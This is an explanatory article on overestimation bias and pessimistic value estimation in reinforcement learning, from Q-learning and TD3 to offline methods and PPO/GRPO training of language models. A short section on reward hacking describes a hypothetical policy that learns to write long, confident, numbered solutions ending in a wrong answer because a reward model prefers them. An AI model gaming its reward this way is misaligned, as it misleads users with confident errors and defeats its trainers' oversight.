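# Overestimation Bias and Pessimism in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models

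## What is overestimation bias, and how are language models trained by reinforcement?

Overestimation bias is a systematic tendency to estimate values as higher than they really are. It appears when a learning system selects the option with the highest estimate, since that estimate is often the highest partly because it is too high. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. In reinforcement learning, where a program improves its behaviour from rewards, the program acts on the inflated estimates and may also train further estimates on them. Researchers first studied the problem in small decision tasks and video games. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to train large language models, and some of these training systems estimate how well an unfinished text will turn out.

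### Values, critics and bootstrapping

A robot stands in a corridor and receives a numerical *reward* after each action. It can leave the building, which ends the episode with a reward of 0, or open a door into a room, which also gives a reward of 0 but continues the episode. The room has ten buttons. Pressing any of them ends the episode and gives a random reward, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 2. The corridor and the room are *states*, while leaving, opening the door and pressing a button are *actions*. The *return* from a given point is the sum of the rewards from there to the end of the episode. Many systems multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, but here γ is 1.

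The rule that chooses actions is the *policy*, written π. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … | start in s, take a, then follow π]

Suppose the robot opens the door half the time and then presses a button at random. Opening the door has an action value Q of −0.5, and leaving has an action value of 0. The *value* V of the corridor, before the robot has picked an action, is the average of the two, −0.25. The *advantage* of an action is the difference Q − V, which is +0.25 for leaving and −0.25 for opening the door.

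The robot knows none of these numbers at first. It estimates them with a learned table or network called the *critic*, which can be trained in two basic ways. The first uses the *Monte Carlo return*, the reward that the robot actually collected. If an episode goes through the door to button 7 and earns a reward of 1.7, the return for opening the door is 1.7. These returns are right on average, but any one of them can be far off. The second, *bootstrapping*, moves the estimate for the door towards the reward for opening it plus the critic's current estimate of the room's value. The robot can then learn before the episode ends, and the targets usually vary less, but any error in the estimate for the room passes into the estimate for the door.

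Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, bootstraps with a maximum. Its target for an action is

reward + γ × maxₐ Q(next state, a)

because it estimates the value of behaving as well as possible from the next state onwards, whatever the robot does at present.

The source of the data also matters. Learning is *on-policy* when the robot trains on episodes from its current policy, and *off-policy* when the episodes come from another policy or an earlier version of its own. *Offline* learning is off-policy learning from a fixed log, without collecting more data. If the log contains no press of button 10, a neural critic still estimates a value for it, and no later experience will test that estimate.

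### Why the maximum of noisy estimates is too high

Suppose the robot presses each button four times and averages the payments. Each of the ten averages is an unbiased estimate of −0.5, with a standard error of 2/√4 = 1. Q-learning then takes the largest average as the value of the room. The largest average usually comes from a button that paid more than −0.5 by luck, and the low averages don't offset this error because the maximum ignores them.

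The general statement is Jensen's inequality, applied to the maximum, which is a convex function:

E[maxₐ Q(s, a)] ≥ maxₐ E[Q(s, a)]

Schmitt-Förster and Sutter (2024), in *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging*, write this out for the Q-learning target, with the learned parameters as the random quantity. A short proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) makes the cause clearer. It compares the option with the highest estimate, the pick, with the option that is truly best. The pick's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its error, estimate minus true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. The best option's error averages zero, so the pick's error averages zero or more. The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent or normally distributed.

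How large is the excess? For two equally good actions with independent standard normal errors X and Y, a few lines suffice. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them:

max(X, Y) = (X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2

The first term averages zero. The difference X − Y is normal with variance 2, so its absolute value averages 2/√π, and half of that is 1/√π, or about 0.56. For ten actions, the maximum falls below x only if all ten errors do, which happens with probability Φ(x)¹⁰, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The maximum then averages about 1.54.

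van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, demonstrated the growth by simulation. They gave every action the same true value, added independent standard normal errors, computed a single Q-learning update and averaged 100 repetitions for each number of actions. The bias rose with the number of actions. They also derived an exact result for errors spread uniformly between −1 and 1, where the excess with m actions is (m − 1)/(m + 1). The table sets the two kinds of error side by side. Ben-Haim reproduces the normal figures up to ten from a 2006 article by the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler, and the last normal figure is a simulation result from 苏 (2025), in *Asymptotic Estimation of the Maximum of n Normal Random Variables*.

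| Equally good actions | Excess with standard normal errors | Excess with uniform errors between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.82 |
| 4,096 | 3.63 | 1.00 |

With normal errors, the excess keeps growing with the number of actions n, but more and more slowly, roughly as √(2 ln n). If the errors are bounded, the excess can't exceed the bound. The robot's ten-button room looks worth −0.5 + 1.54 = 1.04 on average, while a room with two such buttons would look worth 0.06.

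Overestimation does not require random errors. van Hasselt and colleagues proved that if the errors across m equally good actions sum to zero and their average square is C, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)). This lower bound falls as m grows, unlike the overestimation in the table, because it describes the mildest case, in which the estimates for all actions but one are slightly too high and the last is far too low. Independent errors seldom follow this pattern.

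In a further demonstration, the same researchers gave ten actions identical true values that varied smoothly with the state. They fitted a polynomial for each action to noise-free values at a few states, leaving out a different pair of neighbouring states each time. The ten curves differed in the gaps, and the highest curve at each state was above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible polynomials matched every sample they were fitted to, but overestimated more where samples were missing. A neural critic also has to estimate values between samples, so it can make the errors that lead to overestimation even when nothing in the environment is random.

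The excess is largest when the options are equally good. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, recalculated it for three options whose true values are spaced Δ apart, again with errors of standard deviation 1. The excess is 0.85 at Δ = 0, 0.54 at Δ = 1, 0.21 at Δ = 2 and 0.07 at Δ = 3. It shrinks because the truly best option is selected more often as the gap widens. Their original article, which had a simulation error, gave only 0.22 at Δ = 1, making the excess seem to shrink much faster than it does.

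The excess also shrinks when the estimates share errors. Suppose two options have equal value, and each estimate is one unit too high or one unit too low with equal probability. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time, and the average excess is 0.5 units. The average is zero if the two errors are always the same, and one unit if they are always opposite.

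### How bootstrapping carries the excess back

So far the error affects only the value estimates in the room. Once the critic bootstraps, the target for opening the door becomes 0 + 1.04, while the target for leaving stays at 0. The robot opens the door and loses 0.5 per episode on average, although it measured the corridor's own rewards perfectly. Any state that leads to the corridor then gets a value of 1.04, when the correct value is 0. Monte Carlo returns would expose the mistake, because the robot would press its highest-rated button again and collect −0.5 on average. It can't press the button again when it learns from an offline log.

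Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that overestimating every action by the same amount would do no harm, because the ranking of actions would not change. In the corridor, the bias causes trouble because it raises the estimate for the door but not for the exit. They also distinguish this bias from deliberate optimism, in which a system adds a bonus to uncertain actions to encourage exploration. Overestimation arises after an update, in estimates that look certain.

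*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) reports severe overestimation in simulated roulette. The player chooses among 170 one-dollar bets and the option to walk away, which pays nothing. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average and returns the player to the same table, so every target for a bet includes the maximum over the same 171 estimates, discounted by γ = 0.95. After 100,000 rounds of updates, Q-learning valued every bet at between 22.63 and 22.67 dollars. With a learning rate that shrank more slowly, the values were between 9.58 and 9.64 dollars, still far above the true value, which is a small loss. By then the estimates for the bets differed by only a few cents, so choosing the maximum can have added little new overestimation. The earlier overestimation persisted because each update moves it toward 95 per cent of its current size, in ever smaller steps.

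Overestimation also occurs in complex games. DQN, a version of Q-learning with a deep neural network, learned to play Atari video games from the screen. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared its average value estimates with the discounted return that the finished policy actually collected. The estimates were too high in all 49 games, by varying amounts. DQN played *Pong* optimally despite slight overestimation, but in *Asterix* and *Wizard of Wor* its scores fell as the estimates rose sharply. Double critics and similar remedies aim to prevent such collapses.

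### Text generation as a decision process

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, so text generation fits the same scheme. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action as the next token. The policy is the language model itself, which assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The next state is the old text with the new token added, so the transition involves no chance. An episode ends when the model produces an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. The reward is zero for every token before the last, and for the last token it is R(x, y), a score for the whole response y to the prompt x. *Hista and Numca* (2026) uses the same set-up and fixes γ at 1, so the final reward counts in full even at the first token.

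Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 6?", and a correct answer earns 1 while anything else earns 0. The value of a partial response is then the probability that the model, continuing from there, ends up with 102. After "17 × 6 = 10" that might be 0.9. Adding a "2" takes it close to 1, and adding a "7" takes it close to 0. Since a token in mid-response earns no reward and leads to one known state, its action value equals the value of the text with that token added. It is still uncertain how the model will continue and how well the critic predicts the value. The number of actions is the size of the vocabulary, commonly tens of thousands, so an algorithm that took the maximum over learned token values would choose among far more options than the robot has buttons.

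Researchers also divide the text into actions in other ways. *CPGD* (2025) presents a response-level view alongside the token-level one. In the response-level view, the whole response is a single action, so the episode lasts one step and there is no later state to bootstrap from. *From r to Q* (2024) calls this framing a contextual bandit. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes an intermediate choice, in which each action is a reasoning step, a chunk of tokens that ends at a special delimiter. The set of possible actions is then infinite.

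### Reward models, verifiers and the KL penalty

The score R(x, y) commonly comes from a reward model or a verifier. A *reward model* is a network that learns from preferences. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and training fits the scores to their choices, usually through the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability. A *verifier* is a program or rule that checks the response, for instance by running unit tests on code or comparing the final answer with 102. It typically returns 1 or 0.

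Training against a reward model usually includes a brake. *MT-RewardTree* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback typically maximizes a KL-constrained objective. In its common form this is

E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is a reference model, normally the language model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The *KL penalty* is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), and β sets its price. A token that the policy makes twice as probable as the reference does adds β ln 2, or 0.69β, to the cost whenever the policy samples it. Many implementations charge the penalty token by token, in which case the rewards before the last token are no longer exactly zero.

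### PPO and GRPO

The simplest way to train on these scores is to raise the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward. These updates are very noisy, so a *baseline* b is usually subtracted from the reward. Han and Hu show why this leaves the average update unchanged. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so its product with b also averages to zero, as long as b does not depend on the response being scored. The two best-known algorithms for language models differ mainly in how they obtain the baseline.

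Proximal policy optimization (*PPO*), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, learns it. A critic V predicts the return from every partial response, and the algorithm computes an advantage Âₜ for each token. It then maximizes the average over tokens of

min(ρₜÂₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Âₜ)

where ρₜ is the probability of the token under the policy in training, divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. If the advantage is positive, the objective stops rising once ρₜ passes 1 + ε. If it is negative, lowering ρₜ below 1 − ε brings no further gain. Each round of updates therefore has little incentive to move the policy far. The minimum in this formula compares two versions of the policy objective and has nothing to do with taking the lower of two value estimates.

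The advantages usually come from generalized advantage estimation (*GAE*), which builds on one-step errors of the critic:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

With γ = 1 and λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel, and the advantage equals the Monte Carlo return minus V(sₜ). With λ = 0, the advantage equals δₜ, which relies on the critic's estimate of the next state's value.

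In one example, a three-token answer is wrong and receives a reward of 0. The critic estimates the value as 0.5 before the first token, 0.8 after it and 0.4 after the second, so the errors are +0.3, −0.4 and −0.4. The first token's advantage is +0.3 at λ = 0, −0.44 at λ = 0.95 and −0.5 at λ = 1. If the 0.8 was a mistake, that mistake can reinforce the token when λ is small, but at λ = 1 the 0.8 cancels out of the calculation. λ often affects the critic's training too, because the usual target for V(sₜ) is Âₜ + V(sₜ). This target is the Monte Carlo return at λ = 1 and is partly bootstrapped at lower values.

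A value function over partial responses is often hard to learn, as Han and Hu observe. Group relative policy optimization (*GRPO*), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues proposed in 2024, does without one. For each prompt the policy writes G responses, and each response receives the advantage

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

All tokens of the response share this number, which enters a clipped objective like PPO's. If one of four attempts at 17 × 6 is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, each gets 0 and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. The group average estimates the prompt's value from rewards the policy actually received, without bootstrapping. However, GRPO penalizes a sound first step in a failed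 solution as much as the mistake that made the solution fail.

The group average includes the reward of the response being compared with it, which seems to violate the condition on baselines. Han and Hu show that for Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, the gradient estimate equals the one from a leave-one-out average multiplied by (G − 1)/G. The learning rate absorbs this constant.

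Both PPO and GRPO generate fresh text as they train, but typical training is still somewhat off-policy. According to Han and Hu, modern systems generate text with one engine and compute gradients with another, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters. In asynchronous systems, the generating policy may also lag behind the policy being trained. Weighting each sample by the ratio of new to old probability corrects for this in principle. But the ratio for a whole response is a product over tokens, so a ratio of 1.001 at each of 10,000 tokens multiplies to about 22,000. Ratios for single tokens stay manageable, but they correct only the choice of token at each state, and the states are still distributed as they were under the old policy.

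### Reward hacking

PPO and GRPO train a policy to increase whatever score it receives. That score is the *proxy reward*, and the quality the designers want is the *true reward*. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that raises the proxy reward without raising the true reward. Suppose a reward model has learned from comparisons in which people tended to prefer long worked solutions. Early in training, the policy answers the question about 17 × 6 with just "102". Later it produces five confident numbered steps, a paragraph headed "Check" and the answer 112. The reward model gives the second response a higher score, but a verifier that compared the final number with 102 would give it 0.

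## How do control and offline algorithms keep value estimates low?

Q-learning uses the same estimates to pick the next action and to value it, so an estimate that is too high by luck goes straight into the target. Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* divides the two jobs between separate critics, Q₁ and Q₂. Each update changes only one of them, chosen at random. For Q₁ the target is

reward + γ × Q₂(next state, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q₁

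and for Q₂ the critics swap roles. In the robot's room, suppose each critic averages its own four presses of every button. Q₁ rates button 7 highest because those four presses happened to pay well. The four presses behind Q₂ had no share in that luck, so their average is −0.5 in expectation. The room then looks worth −0.5 on average instead of Q-learning's 1.04, and the door no longer looks better than the exit.

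This target is unbiased for the button that Q₁ picks, but that button is not always the best one. If two buttons' true values differ by 1 and each estimate has a standard error of 1, Q₁ picks the worse button 24 per cent of the time, so the target averages 0.24 below the better button's value. Double Q-learning therefore tends to underestimate the highest value when the options differ.

Neural networks make it harder to keep the two critics separate. Double DQN, which van Hasselt and colleagues tested on Atari games in 2016, trains only one critic. It picks the action with that critic and values it with the *target network*, an older copy of the critic that stays fixed for a while so that the targets don't shift at every update. This copy shares most of the critic's errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated in every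 one of 57 Atari games except *Montezuma's Revenge*. Their algorithm trains two value functions on each other's estimates. It reduced overestimation in 42 games and scored higher than Double DQN in 47, although the two functions shared most of their layers. Fully separate networks overestimated even less, and often underestimated.

### Why an actor climbs towards errors

A simulated robot chooses motor torques, which vary continuously, so no program can list all its actions and take the maximum of their estimated values. *Actor-critic* algorithms train a second network, the *actor*, as the policy. In DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues published in 2015, the actor π outputs one action for each state. Training adjusts the actor's parameters to raise the critic's estimate Q(s, π(s)). The critic's target, r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), uses the actor's action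 in the next state s′ instead of a maximum over actions.

The actor's gradient steps reintroduce the maximum because they move it toward the action with the highest estimated value. Suppose the true value of a torque a is −a², so the best torque is 0, but the critic estimates −a² + 0.2a. This estimate is exact at 0, but its slope there is positive, so the actor moves to 0.1, where the estimate is +0.01 and the true value is −0.01. If the critic instead estimates −a² − 0.2a, the actor moves to −0.1, where the estimate is again +0.01 and the true value is −0.01. The two errors cancel at any fixed torque, but in both cases the actor moves to a torque whose value the critic overestimates.

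Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved a general version of this. They compared two small updates of the same actor, one that follows the learned critic and one that follows the true values, which are unknown in practice. The first update gives an actor whose estimated value is at least as high as the second's, but whose true value is no higher. So if the critic does not underestimate the second actor on average, it must overestimate the first. Ben-Haim's proof about picking the highest of several estimates has the same structure. The overestimate from one update may be tiny, but it can grow over many updates, because when the critic gives a poor action a high value, the actor shifts towards that action and the next targets include that value.

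They then measured the bias for DDPG on Hopper and Walker2d, which are simulated one-legged and two-legged robots in MuJoCo. Over a million training steps, they compared the critic's average estimate for 10,000 states with the average discounted return of 1,000 episodes run with the current policy. DDPG clearly overestimated returns on both robots.

The actor-critic form of Double DQN, the remedy used on Atari, overestimated about as much as DDPG, because the actor changes slowly and the critic and its target network therefore remain nearly identical. A full version of Double Q-learning, with two actors and two critics, overestimated less but did not remove the bias. Its critics are not independent, since they learn from the same stored experience and from each other's estimates. In some states the second critic, Q₂, gives the first actor's action an even higher value than the first critic,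 Q₁, does, although that actor was trained to choose actions with high Q₁ values.

### TD3

Fujimoto and colleagues therefore capped the second estimate at the first, which amounts to taking the smaller of the two. They called this *clipped double Q-learning* and built it into TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient). TD3 has one actor and two critics, each with a slowly changing target copy, marked here with a prime. For every stored step from s to s′, training proceeds as follows:

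1. The target actor proposes an action for s′, and the algorithm adds a little random noise, giving ã = π′(s′) + ε.
2. Both target critics evaluate ã, and the smaller estimate sets the target, y = r + γ min(Q₁′(s′, ã), Q₂′(s′, ã)).
3. Both critics move towards y.
4. At every second update, the actor moves to raise Q₁, and the three target copies move 0.5 per cent of the way towards the current networks.

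Taking the minimum of two value estimates may make the target too low. Fujimoto and colleagues preferred underestimation because it spreads less than overestimation. The actor moves towards overestimated actions and carries their values into later targets, whereas it avoids underestimated ones. The researchers also noted that the minimum has the benefit of favouring states whose values the critics can estimate precisely, because its expected value falls as the variance of the estimates rises.

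The other three parts deal with noise. A target copy that moves 0.5 per cent of the way towards its network at each update needs about 138 updates to close half the gap. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) instead copies the critic's weights outright at fixed intervals. On Hopper, estimates settled at similar levels with fast or slow target copies when the policy was fixed, but fast copies made them diverge once the actor learned from the critic. Updating the actor half as often as the critic gives the critic time to correct its errors first. The noise ε, which has a standard deviation of 0.2 and is clipped at ±0.5, averages the critic's estimates over neighbouring actions, so a narrow false peak has less influence.

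Fujimoto and colleagues removed the parts of TD3 one at a time. The table gives the average return at the end of training over ten runs of a million steps each. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner, and Ant is a four-legged one. The last four rows use TD3's network sizes and settings, and the two double-estimator rows also keep its delayed updates and smoothing.

| Algorithm | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
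|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without delayed updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| TD3 without smoothing | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| TD3 without the minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Double Q-learning in place of the minimum | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| Double DQN in place of the minimum | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |
| DDPG with TD3's settings | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |

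TD3's minimum over two critics matters most on Ant, where removing it cuts the return by four fifths. On HalfCheetah, removing it changes little, and both double estimators come close to TD3 or exceed it. Adding only the minimum to the DDPG baseline raised the return on Ant from 564 to 3,819 but lowered it on HalfCheetah from 8,401 to 6,470, an early sign that low estimates can reduce returns in control tasks.

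### How far the minimum lowers an estimate

Suppose two critics estimate the value of one action, each without bias, with independent normal errors X and Y of standard deviation σ. The minimum mirrors the formula for the maximum:

min(X, Y) = (X + Y)/2 − |X − Y|/2

As with the maximum, the second term averages σ/√π, so the minimum lies about 0.56σ too low. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the difference X − Y has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ) instead of 2σ², and the shortfall becomes

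σ√((1 − ρ)/π)

At ρ = 0.5 it is 0.40σ, at ρ = 0.9 it is 0.18σ, and at ρ = 1 the second critic changes nothing.

These figures apply when the action is chosen independently of both critics. But TD3's actor is trained to maximize Q₁, so it picks an action whose value Q₁ already overestimates. The next table shows the target's average error when ten actions are equally good and the critics' errors are independent across actions, with a standard deviation of 1.

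| Correlation between the critics' errors | Minimum, for an action fixed in advance | Q₂ alone, for the action Q₁ rates highest | Minimum, for the action Q₁ rates highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.56 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | −0.40 | +0.77 | +0.67 |
| 0.9 | −0.18 | +1.38 | +1.28 |
| 1 | 0.00 | +1.54 | +1.54 |

With independent critics, the minimum is almost unbiased for the selected action, because Q₁ is usually the higher of the two and the minimum is therefore nearly always Q₂'s unbiased estimate. With a correlation of 0.9, more than four fifths of the original overestimation of 1.54 remains, and taking the minimum reduces the bias by only 0.10 more than plain double estimation does.

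Correlated errors are likely in practice. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that clipped double Q-learning trains both critics on the same samples, towards the same target, for the same action, which removes most of the separation between critics in Double Q-learning. In their Atari experiments, overestimation fell as the two value functions shared fewer layers, and fell further when each had its own replay buffer. But greater separation also lowered scores. The version with shared layers beat Double DQN by 31 per cent in the aggregate score, while fully separate networks beat it by 23 per cent, and separate networks with separate data did much worse.

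The formula for two critics also shows that the minimum is their mean minus their standard deviation, since |X − Y|/2 is the standard deviation of two numbers. Many algorithms use the general form

mean − β × standard deviation

where β sets the degree of pessimism and has nothing to do with the price of the KL penalty. At β = 0 the result is the plain average, and a negative β gives an optimistic estimate that encourages exploration. Taking the minimum of a larger ensemble resembles raising β. For independent normal errors, the expected minimum lies 0.85σ below the mean with three critics, 1.54σ with ten and 3.04σ with 500.

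### SAC, REDQ and TQC

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, developed SAC at the same time as TD3. It too learns off-policy from stored experience, with target networks and the smaller of two critics. Its actor is random, though, and earns a bonus for staying random. The objective adds the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its actions are, to every reward. The target becomes

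y = r + γ(min(Q₁′(s′, a′), Q₂′(s′, a′)) − α log π(a′ | s′))

where the algorithm samples a′ from the current policy. An unlikely action has a very negative log-probability and so adds to the target. The temperature α sets the size of this bonus, and *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) adjusts it automatically to keep the entropy near a chosen level. Because a′ is random, SAC averages over nearby actions without TD3's added noise. Haarnoja and colleagues could train the algorithm with one critic, but two made it learn faster. *Off-policy Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Exploration and Distribution Correction* (2021) describes SAC's minimum as a lower confidence bound on the true value, although the two networks differ only in their random starting weights.

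SAC's actor also climbs the minimum of both critics, where TD3's climbs Q₁ alone. This reopens the door to selection, because some action will have two lucky estimates. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, analysed the case in which an algorithm takes the minimum over M critics for each action and then the maximum over actions. For independent errors they proved that the bias is zero or positive at M = 1, never rises as M grows, and becomes negative if M is large enough. In the ten-button room, with a standard error of 1 for every estimate, the numbers are:

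| Critics in the minimum | Average error of the room's value | Apparent value of the room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.54 | 1.04 |
| 2 | +0.67 | 0.17 |
| 3 | +0.26 | −0.24 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| 10 | −0.71 | −1.21 |

With two critics in this example, the room still looks better than leaving. A third critic is enough to produce the right decision, although the estimate is still too high. The number of critics needed to remove the bias depends on how many actions are compared and how noisy the estimates are, so no fixed number suits every task.

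REDQ, the algorithm in the same paper, separates this choice from the size of the ensemble. It keeps N = 10 critics, and for each update it draws M = 2 of them at random and uses the lower of their two estimates to form the target. It trains all ten critics towards that target and trains the actor to maximize their average. In the paper's theory, the expected bias depends only on M, so adding critics reduces the variance of the average without lowering the target. The extra stability let REDQ make 20 critic updates per simulator step, whereas SAC normally makes one.

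Chen, Wang and colleagues measured the bias throughout training by subtracting Monte Carlo returns from the critics' estimates. They recorded both the average error and its spread across states and actions, because only uneven errors can change how actions rank. On Ant, REDQ underestimated slightly and evenly, while SAC with 20 updates per step had errors that varied widely between actions and fluctuated over time. An ensemble average without a minimum did better than SAC but learned more slowly than REDQ. Larger values of M made the estimates too low for good learning.

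TQC (truncated quantile critics) lowers its targets in finer steps than taking the minimum over critics allows. In *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020) objected that the minimum discards every estimate except the lowest and can be adjusted only by adding or removing a whole critic. (REDQ later allowed a fractional number on average, by drawing sometimes two critics and sometimes three.) Each TQC critic predicts a distribution of possible returns as 25 values that stand for its quantiles. The algorithm pools the values from five critics, sorts all 125, drops the highest few and builds the target from the rest. The actor maximizes the average of all 125, because the critics have already learned from truncated targets and truncating again would lower the values twice.

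Kuznetsov and colleagues typically dropped about the highest 8 per cent of the pooled predictions. If the predictions are roughly normal, this lowers their mean by 0.16 standard deviations. On HalfCheetah, their method, TQC, reached an average return of 18,090, compared with 15,120 for TD3 and 12,410 for SAC. On Walker2d, it reached 7,030, compared with 5,110 for TD3 and 5,760 for SAC. They chose the number of dropped values separately for each robot, which gave TQC an advantage in this comparison.

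The spread that TQC truncates includes real randomness as well as estimation error. One button in the robot's room gives an average reward of −0.5, with a standard deviation of 2. Even after a million presses, the average without the top 8 per cent of rewards is −0.82. The minimum over several critics would approach −0.5, because with that much data the critics' estimates would be nearly the same.

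### Learning from a fixed log

The algorithms described so far can correct an overestimated action by trying it, but offline algorithms can't, because they learn only from logged data. The critic's errors are largest for actions that rarely or never appear in that data, so the actor drifts towards those actions, and bootstrapping spreads the errors to other value estimates.

In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) asked how far taking the minimum could solve this on its own. Their method, SAC-N, uses N critics instead of SAC's two. Training pulls all the critics towards the same targets on logged actions, but their predictions can differ on other actions, so taking the minimum should lower the value estimates of unfamiliar actions most. As expected, with ten critics trained on a HalfCheetah log, the gap between the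 ensemble's mean and its minimum was much larger for random actions than for logged ones, and adding critics increased the difference.

SAC-N outperformed earlier offline algorithms on many logs, but one Hopper log required 500 critics. An and colleagues traced this to correlated errors. If the critics' estimates for a logged action are similar and have the same slope around it, their estimates for nearby unlogged actions are similar too. The shared slope may be wrong, but taking the minimum barely lowers the estimate because the critics differ so little. Their fix, EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic), adds a term to the training loss that pushes the slopes apart, and it needs about a tenth as many critics. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls the large ensemble SAC-N's main practical weakness.

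CQL (conservative Q-learning), which Aviral Kumar and colleagues published in 2020, needs no ensemble to be conservative. An and colleagues write its loss as the usual squared error plus a penalty:

squared bootstrapping error + c × (average Q over actions from μ − average Q over logged actions)

Here μ is a policy that favours the actions with the highest current estimates, and c sets the strength. Minimizing the loss pushes down the values of attractive actions and pushes up those of logged ones. In a table with one entry per action, setting the derivative to zero gives

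Q(a) = target − (c/2) × (μ(a)/d(a) − 1)

where d(a) is the action's share of the log. Suppose the log contains action A 90 per cent of the time and action B 10 per cent, while μ picks each half the time. CQL lowers B by 2c and raises A by 0.22c. Averaged over μ's own choices, the value falls by 0.89c, and this average can never rise. For an action missing from the log, d(a) is zero and the squared error offers no resistance at all, so only the network's tendency to give similar actions similar values limits the fall.

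IQL (implicit Q-learning), which Ilya Kostrikov, Ashvin Nair and Sergey Levine published in 2021, never evaluates an unlogged action during training. It learns V from logged actions with an *expectile loss*:

L(u) = |τ − 1(u < 0)| × u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The indicator 1(u < 0) equals 1 when V is above Q and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5 the loss weights underestimates and overestimates equally, and V becomes the average of the logged actions' values. At τ = 0.9 it weights an underestimate nine times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, so V moves up towards the values of the best logged actions. If half the logged actions in a state are worth 1 and half are worth 0, V becomes 0.9. If only one in ten is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, V becomes 0.5. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the highest value among the logged actions.

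The critic Q then learns from the target r + γV(s′), and the policy learns to imitate logged actions, with more weight on those whose Q exceeds V. But an overestimated action raises the expectile just as a good one does. If many logged actions have the same true value and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, V is 0.86σ too high at τ = 0.9. IQL therefore also uses the smaller of two critics' estimates when it computes u.

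### What pessimism guarantees

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the offline problem with two options. Option 1 has an average reward of 1 and option 2 has an average reward of 0, both with noise of standard deviation 1. The log contains only one sample of option 2, and the rest are of option 1. Picking the option with the higher average in the log goes wrong whenever option 2's single reward exceeds option 1's average, which happens with a probability of about 0.16 when the log is long. Adding more samples of option 1 never removes this risk.

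The *lower confidence bound* subtracts a penalty that depends on how often the log contains the option:

penalty = √(2 ln(4A/δ)/n)

where A is the number of options, n is the count for this option, and δ is the accepted probability of failure. With δ = 0.1 and a log of 1,000 entries, the penalty is 0.09 for option 1 and 2.96 for option 2. The single payment would now have to exceed about 3.87 to mislead the algorithm, which happens roughly once in 18,000 logs.

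The guarantee takes three steps. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, every true value lies within one penalty of its estimate. The best option's true value is therefore at most its lower bound plus twice its penalty. The chosen option has the highest lower bound, and its true value is at least that bound. It follows that

loss from choosing wrongly ≤ 2 × penalty of the best option

The bound on the loss doesn't include the penalties of the other options, so the algorithm needs enough data only on the best option. Theorists call this condition single-policy or partial coverage. If the best option makes up a share 1/C of a log with N entries, and N is large enough, the loss is at most 4√(C ln(4A/δ)/N) with probability at least 1 − δ.

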